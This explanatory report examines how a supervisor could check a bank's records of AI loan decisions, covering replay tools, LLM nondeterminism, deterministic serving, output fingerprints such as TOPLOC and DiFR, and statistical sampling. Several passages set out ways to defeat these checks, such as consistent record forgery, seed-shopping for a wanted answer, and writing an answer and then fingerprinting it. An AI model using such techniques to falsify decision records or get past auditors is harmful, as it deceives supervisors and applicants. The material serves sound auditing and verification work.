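A consistent alteration takes little skill, because the bank already has the software that computes *F*. Someone can enter 13,000, run the pipeline and save the output. Debugging tools make this even easier. ActiveGraph can branch a run at any event, change something and continue, producing a complete history of a run that might have happened. This is useful to developers, but a bank could also use it to forge convincing records.

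Altering a record takes more work if other records depend on it. The income may also have gone into a monthly average, a report to the bank's board and the fraud team's database. Someone inside the bank can recompute all of these, but copies that have left the bank stay as they were.

Rhodes and Kang tested their checks by replacing, reordering and deleting events in recorded runs. The checks rejected every altered log in 10,000 trials of each kind of attack. But the attackers in these trials could not forge a signature or repair the hash links. The paper's guarantee also assumes that the recorder's signing key stays with a trusted party, and a supervisor can't assume that the bank it is inspecting is one.

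### Replay in current products

Confluent's *Build Compliant AI Agents With Stateful Stream Processing* proposes an "Agent Decision Record", a stream of events in Kafka that covers every input, document lookup, policy check, tool call, human override and final action. The software also maintains seven kinds of state: the case, the legal obligations that apply, the evidence, the model version, consents, risk scores and the audit log. To replay a decision, the bank reloads the events with the matching snapshots. If the model searched a database of documents, the record identifies a saved copy of that database.

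Confluent's replay reconstructs what the agent knew and which decision it logged, without running the model. This helps an examiner understand a decision. Confluent also claims that this "proves to an auditor precisely what the agent did", but a consistently altered record would reconstruct equally well. Detecting the alteration would depend on the hash links and signatures that the proposal also includes. The proposal is a vendor's design and comes without measurements. Its most practical advice is to reconstruct a past decision as a drill before letting agents act on their own.

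Workflow engines such as Temporal use replay for a different purpose, to recover from crashes. They keep a history of each long-running process and rerun its code against that history to get back to where it stopped. Confluent, which competes with them, argues that calls to language models can cause errors or duplicate actions on replay unless developers isolate them carefully. The warning seems fair, but it isn't a reason to avoid these engines, because they can reuse the model's answer if the history contains it as an event, as ActiveGraph does.

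dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, keeps the model further away from the state. The model may only propose a change, in a fixed format. An ordinary program checks the proposal, logs it and carries it out, so replay never depends on what the model might say a second time.

NovaFabric, the recorder of agents' runs mentioned earlier, comes closest to a finished replay tool. It saves each run as a "capsule", a folder with the model calls, tool calls, software environment and replay rules. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes five replay modes, but only two of them run anything:

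| Mode | What it does |
|---|---|
| Forensic | Displays the record |
| Semantic | Scores how similar the recorded responses are as text |
| Exact | Reports whether the run is eligible for an exact repeat, without repeating it |
| Mocked | Runs the program again with recorded responses |
| Intervention (experimental) | Runs it again with one response changed |

An examiner told that a run passed an "exact" replay should know that the replay did not execute anything. On its project page, NovaFabric also disclaims exact replay of models hosted by other companies.

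The mocked mode is the pipeline replay described above. It stops if the program makes a call with no recorded response or finishes with a recorded response unused. An operator can turn these checks off, but some model calls may then go to the real provider. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so the examiner should still disconnect the machine from the network.

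In the project's own measurements, recording added 0.41 to 0.55 milliseconds to each intercepted call, or 0.5% of a call that took 102 milliseconds. Starting a full recording took 4.56 seconds on average, whatever the size of the job. That would be far too slow if a bank started a new process for every loan, but it hardly matters for a service that runs all day.

NovaFabric drops events when its queues fill up, to avoid delaying the program it records, and logs the loss in `capture-health.json`. A replay will usually stop where a model response is missing. The file may show why, but the response is lost, so that decision can no longer be replayed. Sealing is optional. Until the bank turns it on, NovaFabric has no signature to check the files against, and anyone who can write to the folder can replace the whole capsule with a consistent one.

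### Should the guarantee cover re-execution?

Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that a guarantee about an agent's actions should cover what the log captured at the time, not what happens when someone reruns the agent. Nonrepudiation means that nobody can later deny or alter what happened. They exclude reruns because agents' outputs "on stochastic hardware are not bit-reproducible". The same model may give a slightly different answer the next time, so an honest record could fail a replay check.

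K-Veritas adds each chosen action to a hash chain before the action takes effect. An outside service, which sees only hashes, signs the start and end of the chain with a key the operator never holds. If the bank had logged the refusal this way, it could not later replace the record with a consistent version showing an income of 13,000. The K-Veritas paper concedes that software of this kind can't protect against someone who controls the operating system. The bank controls the operating system on its own servers, so it could still have fed K-Veritas false data when it made the decision.

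They are right to put the seal first, since replay can't detect a consistent alteration. But their objection to re-execution concerns the model's output. Once the replay supplies the recorded 0.58, the rest of the bank's code is ordinary software that can give the same result every time. Rerunning that code can expose the logging fault described at the start of this section, which a signature would only have preserved.

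## Running the model again to check its recorded output

Pipeline replay takes the score of 0.58 from the record, so the examiner has to run the model to check it. Keita and Homan object that a model may answer differently the second time, but this is true of only some models. A small scoring model gives the same number every time, while a large language model can give different answers to the same request even when its settings allow no randomness.

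### A scoring model with fixed arithmetic

Suppose the bank's credit model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. The recorded request has an income of 31,000, a loan-to-income ratio of 0.30, debts of 4,200 and 8 months in the job. With money in thousands, the model computes

*z* = 0.07 + 0.02 × 31 − 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.05 × 4.2 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.32

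*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) = 0.58

The examiner can repeat this in a moment. If someone has changed the income in the recorded request to 13,000, along with anything that depends on it, but left the score at 0.58, the re-run exposes the change because it gives a *z* of −0.38 and a score of 0.41. The re-run also exposes a logging fault that recorded 13,000 and everything derived from it when the model used 31,000.

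If the examiner uses the bank's saved program and weights, the two scores should be bitwise identical. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every machine, but computers round fractions, and a newer mathematics library may compute *e*<sup>−*z*</sup> with a different last digit. The bank should therefore keep the library along with the program. If a model like this still fails to reproduce its score, the bank needs to explain why.

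### Why language models differ at temperature zero

Suppose the bank has a large language model read the applicant's documents and answer "approve" or "refuse", with reasons. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one of the tokens. When the temperature setting is zero, the sampler always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same request should produce the same text.

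Running a model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce its recorded output. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a single difference can change the rest of the answer.

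The differences start with rounding. Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4, 4 and 4:

- **From left to right:** 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. The other two 4s disappear in the same way, and the total is 1,230.
- **In pairs:** 1,230 + 4 again rounds to 1,230, but 4 + 4 is 8. Then 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

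The exact sum is 1,242. Real chips keep more digits but add thousands of numbers at a time. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

On a server, the order of the additions depends on how many requests arrive together. The server processes them as a batch on a graphics chip (GPU), and the software divides the additions to keep all the chip's cores busy. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two cores and four numbers to add for each request. When a request runs alone, each core adds two of the numbers and the chip then adds the subtotals. When four requests run together, each core takes whole requests and adds each request's numbers from left to right. The output for one applicant can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, although no information passes between the requests.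 *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), on a widely used program for serving language models, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of differing outputs.

The calculations in a typical language model don't depend on which parallel core finishes first, according to Thinking Machines Lab, although many people blame that unpredictable order for varying output. Its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results. Their explanation seems right for most set-ups, but not all. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that one default component on Nvidia's H100 chip gave varying results even when a request ran alone. In one case a logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens and changed the rest of the answer. Switching the component off stopped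 the variation.

Changing the number or type of GPUs can also significantly change a model's responses, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

These small differences sometimes change the final answer. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server, and the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed. Qi and colleagues found that 2 of 188 tool calls changed with the batch. If loan decisions change at similar rates, between one and three in a hundred could differ when an honest bank reruns its model.

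### Batch-invariant kernels and Vosti's tests

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one step of the calculation on the chip. A **batch-invariant kernel** adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels to get 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman question. On a smaller model, the kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after the researchers improved one kernel. SGLang and vLLM, another common serving program, now offer deterministic modes based on this idea.

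Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these modes against a strict definition. The definition assumes a fixed configuration, which covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the number formats, and any hardware and software that affects results. A system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state get bitwise identical logits, and the same tokens, at every position that both runs reach. The answers don't have to be right, so a program that always returned zeros would satisfy the definition.

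The researchers varied four things that a server may do differently from one run to the next:

- **Batch:** the request runs alone or with others, in different numbers and orders.
- **Chunks:** the server reads the prompt in one go or in pieces.
- **Writing or reading:** the server computes the logits while it writes the answer token by token, or afterwards, while it reads the finished answer as part of a prompt.
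- **Reuse:** the server reads the whole prompt afresh, or reuses saved results from an earlier request that began the same way.

They ran each deterministic mode with two alternative sets of kernels for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. The table gives the number of comparisons in which every bit of the logits matched.

| Mode and attention kernels | Model | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Writing or reading (of 384) | Reuse (of 14) |
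|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
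| SGLang, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

Three of the four combinations matched completely on Llama, but all four had mismatches in every category on Gemma. A bank therefore has to test a product's "deterministic mode" with its own model instead of relying on the manual.

The Gemma results look worse than they would for ordinary use because the prompts were random tokens, with lengths chosen near the points where a server changes its method, and a single differing bit counted as a failure. Most such differences are too small to change the chosen token. But the "writing or reading" test matters a great deal to an examiner, because the quick way to check a long recorded answer is to have the model read it and compute all the logits at once. In a mode that fails this test, the examiner would have to generate the answer again, token by token, to have a chance of matching every bit.

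Vosti is a serving program that uses the same kernel settings for every batch. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A computer-checked proof shows that scheduling and the reuse of saved results can't change the logits for a request, and that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for that request.

The proof assumes that the compiler, the GPU and the researchers' own kernel analyser work correctly. It also assumes that certain intermediate numbers stay finite, which Vosti doesn't check while it runs. The proof covers a single GPU and one fixed configuration, so it doesn't extend to a re-run on a different type of chip. Vosti also doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large models that sends each token through only part of the network.

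### Cheaper ways to get identical bits

Other systems from 2026 avoid most of the slowdown by keeping standard, faster kernels wherever they can.

In *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), the server generates tokens quickly in ordinary batches, then recomputes recent tokens in groups of a fixed size and releases only those that match. At a mismatch, it resumes from the last matching token. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Only requests that need identical output go through the check, so a bank could use it for loan decisions but not for customer chat.

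CoRun processes each prompt separately. When generating answers, it pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries so that the software always divides the additions in the same way. BlockLock protects a single request by keeping its place and width fixed in a fixed-size batch while the requests around it change.

According to **Detent**, many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and the batch affects the result only because the serving program uses it to choose a kernel and its settings. Detent analyses this program, finds the fewest values it has to fix to keep the batch from affecting the choice, and tunes those values for the expected traffic. It doesn't prove that the kernels themselves are batch-invariant, which remains the user's responsibility.

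| System | Reported speed | What a re-run must also repeat |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Near normal when few requests need identical output; SGLang's deterministic mode is up to 56% slower | The size of the groups it checks |
| CoRun | 32.6 milliseconds per step, against 19.4 normally and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels | The padded batch size |
| BlockLock | 2.15 to 2.22 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode | The batch size and the width reserved for the request |
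| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the serving programs' own deterministic modes | The values fixed during tuning |

These figures come from different models, machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. CoRun's own measurement implies that a step takes about 1.7 times as long as normal. Qi and colleagues built a similar system for comparison, and it took more than three times as long as ordinary batching. They point out that padding wastes more work when few requests are running.

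Detent's results, measured on models with 30 and 70 billion parameters across four GPUs, are the most encouraging for a bank. If they hold up in production, speed is no longer a good reason to do without repeatable outputs, at least for a model the bank runs itself. But a bank that retunes Detent must keep the earlier tuning values for as long as it keeps the decisions made with them.

### What the bank has to keep

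Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists what determines a model's behaviour, from the training data to the hardware. The bank doesn't need the training data to repeat a decision, because the finished weights already reflect it. It needs everything that affects a run:

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Weights | A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at two bytes each |
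| Number formats | The same weights rounded to fewer bits give different logits |
| The exact tokens sent to the model | A different template around the same question changes the input |
| Serving program, kernels, compiler, drivers and settings | Any of them can change the order of additions |
| Type and number of GPUs | Other chips may divide the work differently |
| Sampler settings and seed | Above temperature zero, they determine which token the sampler picks |

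The **seed** is the number from which the sampler generates its random choices. A bank that can choose the seed for each application can try different seeds until the model gives the answer the bank wants. If the model answers "refuse" with only one seed in 20, the bank would need about 20 attempts to get a refusal, and a re-run with that seed would match the record. To prevent this, the bank can calculate the seed from the application number by a rule it has announced in advance.

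Most of the items in the table are files, which are cheap to store. Hardware is harder to keep, because a bank may replace its GPUs several times while it still has to keep the records. It could keep one old machine running or arrange access to one elsewhere. Otherwise the examiner has to accept small differences between the new output and the recorded one.

The bank should also save the model's outputs for a few hundred test inputs on the day it starts using the model, and give the witness a hash of those outputs. Years later, the examiner can run the same inputs before rerunning the disputed loan. If the new test outputs don't match the saved ones, the set-up has changed, and a mismatch on the loan proves little. If they all match but the loan's output doesn't match its record, that record deserves a much closer look.

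### Models the bank rents

A bank that sends its requests to a vendor's model over the internet has no copy of the weights, doesn't know which chips the vendor used, and can't control how the vendor batches requests. Hatta warns that such a vendor can change the model or withdraw the service. While the model is available, the bank can repeat an old request, but if the answer differs, the cause may be rounding, an unannounced update or an altered record. Once the vendor retires the model, nobody outside the vendor can repeat the request.

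The bank can reduce the problem if the vendor agrees in the contract to keep each retired version for the retention period and re-run selected requests for the supervisor. The bank could also choose a model with downloadable weights and store them itself. Or it could use the rented model only to extract figures from documents and make the decision with its own formula. The examiner could then re-run the formula exactly and compare the extracted figures with the documents.

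Renting the model can help protect the integrity of the records, because the vendor can keep a hash of each request and reply. If the bank later changed the income in its copy of a request, that copy would no longer match the vendor's hash. The bank would have to arrange the hashing in advance, and the vendor would have to keep the hashes for as long as the bank keeps the decisions.

A bank can also test whether the vendor has quietly changed the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier statistical method that compares two samples of answers and needs no access to the weights. The bank could collect answers to a set of prompts when it starts using the model and repeat the prompts every month. This can reveal a changed model, but it can't verify an individual decision.

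### Comparing within a tolerance

When the bits don't match, the examiner can check whether the difference is small enough to be rounding. For a single probability, rounding might turn 0.5800 into 0.5801, while the altered income turns it into 0.41, so a tolerance of 0.001 separates the two. The bank and the examiner should agree on the tolerance beforehand, based on repeated runs with nothing altered. If a score is very close to the cut-off, rounding alone could still turn a refusal into an approval.

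For text, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes saving a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. Every 32 tokens, the server stores the 128 largest activations, which rounding affects least, in 258 bytes. A checker later runs the model on the text, recomputes these values and accepts the stored ones if the differences are below set thresholds. In the researchers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model on computers that the organisers don't control, using TOPLOC to check the computers' work up to 100 times faster than they produce it.

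Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds miss small changes such as quantisation (storing the model's numbers in fewer bits to save money). They also note that a fingerprint shows only that the model produces these activations when it processes the text, not that it generated the text. A bank could write an answer itself, run it through the model and save a valid fingerprint.

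Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. The checker has the model read the recorded answer and uses the original seed to work out which token the sampler should have picked at each position. It then computes the gap between that token and the recorded one:

*δ* = (*ℓ*<sub>expected</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>expected</sub>) − (*ℓ*<sub>recorded</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>recorded</sub>)

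Here *ℓ* is a token's logit, *T* is the temperature, and *g* is the random number the seed gives for that token. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. At temperature zero the random numbers have no effect, and the gap is the difference between the two logits.

Karvonen and colleagues averaged the gaps over groups of tokens and tested how well these averages distinguish a faulty set-up from an honest one. The table shows the results for the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure is the probability that a group from the faulty set-up has a larger average than a group from the honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

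| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Saved attention results stored in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

A companion method, Activation-DiFR, saves fingerprints as TOPLOC does and detects 4-bit weights almost perfectly from only two tokens. Both methods require access to the weights, so outsiders can't use them on a vendor's closed model.

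These rates apply to faults that affect every answer. Karvonen and colleagues mention one such fault, a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone detected it. A check over a few thousand tokens could show that a bank had run a cheaper or faulty version of its approved model.

The average would hardly reveal a single altered decision, because one large gap barely moves it, but the examiner can check the gap for the decisive word. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware, the gap was at most 0.12 for 99.9% of tokens and at most 1.93 for 99.99%, not counting the 0.04% of tokens that the checker's sampler would have excluded. If someone replaced "approve" with "refuse" and the gap is 8, rounding is a very unlikely explanation, but if the gap is 0.05, the examiner can't distinguish a forgery from an honest near-tie.

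### False alarms at a mismatch rate of 1 percent

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, about 99% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs of two 8-billion-parameter models. Suppose a bank's model gives each decision as a single token, and 1% of unaltered decisions come out differently on a re-run. Suppose also that someone has altered 10 of the bank's 10,000 records, and that the re-run exposes all 10.

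Of the 9,990 unaltered records, about 100 also fail to match. The examiner therefore has about 110 mismatches, and only 10 of them, or 9%, are alterations. The total doesn't reveal the bank's alterations either, because the examiner would expect about 100 mismatches without any, and chance would typically move that number up or down by 10.

Suppose an examiner replays a bank's records and finds mismatches in 10 altered records and 100 unaltered ones. A mismatch is then a reason to examine a record, not proof of tampering. The examiner can start with the records whose replayed output differs most and compare them with the hashes held outside the bank. If the bank uses a deterministic serving system, the 100 false alarms disappear and only the 10 altered records mismatch. Without one, exact matching is almost useless for longer answers. If each token independently has a 1% chance of differing,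 an unaltered answer of 100 tokens matches in full only 37% of the time.

### Attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Both of these techniques produce evidence about a run without requiring the examiner to repeat it.

**Attested hardware** is a chip with a protected mode and a private key that the manufacturer built in. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement. If that software also hashes the weights, the input and the output, the signed statement can show that a particular model produced 0.58 from a particular request. The model runs at close to normal speed, and rounding doesn't matter because nobody has to repeat the calculation. But the bank must use such a chip when it makes the decision, since the chip can't attest an old run. The examiner has to trust the manufacturer and the measured software. The bank also has the machine in its own building, where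 it could try to extract the key physically.

A **zero-knowledge proof** relies on mathematics instead of a manufacturer. The bank publishes a commitment to its weights, then proves that the committed model gives the recorded output for the recorded input, without revealing the weights. These proofs are very slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs about 44 minutes for each token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model and 18 days to check it. Karvonen and colleagues instead count both periods as the bank's work, divided between preparation and proving. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to suit everyday decisions.

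Ong and colleagues add that most of these systems require translating the model into a restricted form of arithmetic, which lowers its quality. The proof then covers the translated model, so the bank would have to use that version for its real decisions too. A formula with four inputs is much easier to handle, and a proof for it should be practical. Even so, a proof designed to hide the weights is of little use to a supervisor that can demand them, though it might be more useful to an applicant, who can't.

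### What a match shows

When the re-run matches, the examiner knows that this model gives this output for this input. That rules out an invented score, or an old score left in place after someone changed the request. It doesn't show that the bank ran the model on the day of the refusal, or that this was the model in use at the time. For that, the examiner needs a hash of the model's weights that was sent outside the bank before the decision.

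A match also does not show that the recorded input was the real one. If a forger changes the income to 13,000 and the output to 0.41, the model's own answer for that income, the rerun will match the record bit for bit, and only evidence from outside the bank can expose the change. A deterministic serving system makes this forgery safer for the forger, who knows exactly which output the examiner will get.

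## Integrity tests a supervisor could run

Rerunning the credit model can't show whether the applicant stated an income of 31,000 or 13,000. To find out, the supervisor must combine several tests, including some that use evidence from outside the bank. Supervisors already run comparable tests on mortgage data, securities trades and shop tills.

### What supervisors already check

The published procedure closest to a test of the loan record comes from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates US bank supervisors. Many US lenders must list their mortgage applications in a register. Under the FFIEC (2017) guidelines, an examiner draws a random sample of entries from the register, asks the lender for the matching loan files and compares the two. The fields compared include the income the lender relied on. Any difference the lender can't adequately explain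 counts as an error.

For a register of 501 to 100,000 entries, the full sample is 79 entries. The examiner starts with 35 and stops if no field has two or more errors. If a field has four errors in the full sample, the lender must correct that field throughout the register and file the register again. Examiners ignore differences of up to three days in application date, up to 1,000 dollars in loan amount, and rounding of income to the nearest thousand.

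This comparison would expose a change from 31,000 to 13,000 if it was made in only the register or only the loan file, but not if it was made in both. It also starts from the register, so it can't find an application that the lender never entered there. The guidelines let examiners order a lender to add omitted loans but don't include a method for finding them.

Investment firms report their securities trades to the authority, and the authority's copy of the data serves as the reference. Article 15 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 requires firms to reconcile their trading desks' records regularly against data samples that the authority provides, or against the reports they submitted if it provides none. The UK kept this rule, which appears in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook as *Article 15 Methods and arrangements for reporting financial transactions*. British firms can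 download data extracts for this purpose from the FCA's *Market Data Processor (MDP) entity portal*.

A firm can't secretly edit the authority's copy, so if the trading desk's records are changed later, the two will differ. But the firm makes the comparison itself, and although it must promptly notify the authority of any error or omission it finds, a dishonest firm could fail to do so.

Tax inspectors plant their own entries in till records so that they can check for them later. German officers make undercover purchases, then check that the till recorded the sale and that nobody cancelled it afterwards, according to ACCONSIS's *Cash register inspection*, a tax adviser's guide. They have also been able to inspect tills unannounced since 2018, according to ZDH's *Vorbereitung auf eine Kassen-Nachschau* (2024). Austrian tills must keep a complete, chronological log of cash sales in real time,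 according to WKO's English version of the regulation (2015). RetailForce, a vendor of till software, says an Austrian official has the till issue a receipt for zero euros, checks its signature on the spot and can later look for the receipt in the log.

It is unclear whether any authority has published a replay test for AI decisions. None of the procedures above reruns a model or any of the firm's code, so a supervisor that wants such a test may have to design one.

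### Enforcement over altered and missing records

Some auditors have altered records because an inspection was coming. The audit firm KPMG did badly in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors. Its senior staff then obtained the board's confidential lists of inspection targets and had certain audit papers revised after the audit reports had gone out. KPMG admitted this and paid $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The law firm King & Spalding describes another auditor who altered a file after learning that the PCAOB had selected it.

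The PCAOB (2025) permanently barred an audit partner over papers the partner had created, changed or backdated. The partner gave inspectors altered papers for five audits. When the board opened an investigation, the partner gave investigators the same five sets, along with altered papers for three more audits.

A regulator can also punish a firm for lost or unprotected records without proving intent to hide anything. NYU's *J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* reports that in June 2023 the SEC took action against JPMorgan's brokerage over about 47 million deleted messages from early 2018, in roughly 8,700 mailboxes. NBC Chicago, quoting the SEC's order, reports a $4 million fine. Employees had run deletion tasks in June 2019 because the archiving vendor had led them to believe that the system would protect any message the law required them to keep, but the vendor had not applied the default retention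 settings to one email domain.

Nobody noticed the deletion until October 2019, when staff searched for messages to produce in legal cases. Regulators in at least 12 investigations had asked for messages that no longer existed. Eight of those investigations were the SEC's, and the firm told only one of the eight teams that the deletion had affected what it received.

In 2016 FINRA fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to keep records in write-once format. The failures affected hundreds of millions of records at some firms. FINRA's announcement doesn't mention any altered records, so failing to use the required format was enough for a fine.

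### Seal the log before drawing the sample

If the bank learns which records the examiner wants before it has committed itself to the whole log, it needs to repair only those. Suppose it has altered 10,000 records out of a million. A random sample of 299 would contain about three of them, and the bank could restore three records in minutes and pass. The order of steps should therefore be:

1. The examiner gets the latest checkpoint directly from the witness.
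2. The examiner draws random numbers between 1 and the number of records the checkpoint covers.
3. The bank produces the records at those positions, each with a proof that it belongs to the log under that checkpoint.

If the bank repairs a record after the first step, a proof will fail. The examiner must draw the sample using the record count in the checkpoint, not a list from the bank, because the bank could leave out inconvenient records. Drawing the sample late also protects against leaks of the kind KPMG exploited, because there is no sample to leak beforehand.

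Sealing the log on the day of the examination preserves any alterations the bank has already made. Only a checkpoint taken before an alteration can expose it, so the witness needs to receive checkpoints on a fixed schedule throughout the year.

### How many records to draw

If a share *p* of the records is altered, a randomly drawn record is unaltered with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* drawn records are all unaltered with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of drawing at least one altered record is therefore

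1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For this chance to be at least 95%, the examiner needs a sample size of *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For comparison, the last column shows the same chance with the FFIEC's sample of 79.

| Share altered | Records needed for 95% | Chance with 79 records |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 98% |
| 1% | 299 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.6% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.8% |

The size of the log hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

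If 1% or more of the records had been altered, a sample of 299 would include an altered one at least 95 times in 100. Finding no alterations in such a sample does not mean the log is 95% likely to be free of them.

The FFIEC's thresholds are better suited to detecting careless reporting than fraud. If a lender had altered 1% of the incomes, the examiner would find two or more altered entries among the first 35 only about 5% of the time, and would stop there the rest of the time. In a test for deliberate alteration, one unexplained mismatch should be enough to start an investigation.

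The formula also assumes that the test detects every altered record it checks. If it detects only half, the examiner needs 598 records instead of 299 to find alterations in 1% of the log. No sample is large enough if the test detects none, as when pipeline replay is used on a consistent forgery.

Random sampling is unlikely to find a single altered loan record. In a log of a million records, a sample of 299 has a 0.03% chance of including a given refused applicant's record. The examiner should add loans that applicants have disputed, and draw separate samples from groups of records the bank has a motive to alter. Suppose the bank has altered 100 records, all among 10,000 refusals in one district. Finding one reliably would take a sample of almost 30,000 records from the whole log, but only 299 from those refusals. The FFIEC similarly lets examiners choose which systems to sample according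 to risk.

### Positive controls

To check that the crash test could detect a loss, Shaw ran it on a database set up to lose records. A supervisor should similarly check every test in the programme by planting a known alteration or loss, and should accept a clean result only from a test that found what was planted.

The examiner should plant the faults in a copy of the data or in a test system, so that the real log stays intact. The people running the test shouldn't know which records are affected. They should also get untouched records, because a test that flags every record would find every planted fault.

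A test that finds all 10 planted faults might still miss a quarter of such faults, because a test that detects only 74% of them has about a 5% chance of finding 10 out of 10. If the examiner plants 59 faults and the test finds them all, the examiner can conclude with 95% confidence that the test detects at least 95% of such faults. This conclusion applies only to the kinds of fault that the examiner planted.

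### The test programme

In the table, "rule text" means that a rule requires the result the test checks. Trade reconciliation is the only test that the rule also requires. The other tests are inferred from what the records are supposed to prove.

| Test | Pass criterion | Claim it supports | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to alter or delete a locked record | The storage refuses every attempt and the original bytes remain | Integrity | Rule text for US brokers; inferred for other firms |
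| Verify an exported chain | Every hash and sequence number is correct | Integrity, but only against careless edits | Inferred |
| Compare checkpoints with the witness's copies | Today's log is consistent with every earlier checkpoint | Integrity since each checkpoint | Inferred |
| Match records with outside evidence | Every outside item has one record, with the same contents | Completeness and fidelity | Rule text for securities transactions; inferred for loans |
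| Crash the recorder under load | Every decision a client received has exactly one record | Completeness during faults | Inferred |
| Replay a random sample | Every difference is within the agreed tolerance or has a proven cause | Fidelity of the computation | Inferred |
| Time the production of records | Complete, readable records arrive within the set time | Access | Rule text for US brokers, though without a number of hours |

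The supervisor should set the tolerances and time limits in advance and make sure the firm cannot change them. The SEC found that KPMG auditors had lowered the pass mark of internal training exams by changing a number in a hyperlink. Some passed with less than 25% of their answers correct.

### Attacking the lock

The examiner should use a planted record, because the test could destroy a real one if the lock failed. The bank's usual export program writes a test record to the archive. An administrator with the highest rights in the bank then tries to shorten its retention period, delete that exact version and remove the lock. As a positive control, the same administrator deletes an unlocked record in the same way. If this deletion also fails, the account may lack permission to delete anything, and the refusals are not evidence that the lock works.

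A bank could cheat by offering a properly locked bucket for the test while keeping the real records in another. JPMorgan's brokerage had a similar gap by accident because one email domain lacked the retention settings. The examiner should therefore repeat the attack wherever the bank keeps decision records, and check the lock mode and expiry date of each record in the random sample.

If a broker uses the audit-trail alternative, an examiner can test it by having an employee change the income in a test record and then delete the record. The examiner checks the trail for both actions and asks for the original, which the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) requires the system to be able to recreate. This test protects mainly against weak software, because a dishonest firm could keep a complete trail for the test record and edit the trails of real records.

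### Checking the export and the checkpoints

The examiner copies the exported log to a computer with no connection to the bank and runs a verifier that neither the bank nor its vendor wrote. Shaw's verifier worked on an exported file without access to the database, though the verifier and the recorder came from the same project. The bank has to use a published format for a fully independent check, so that someone else can write the verifier.

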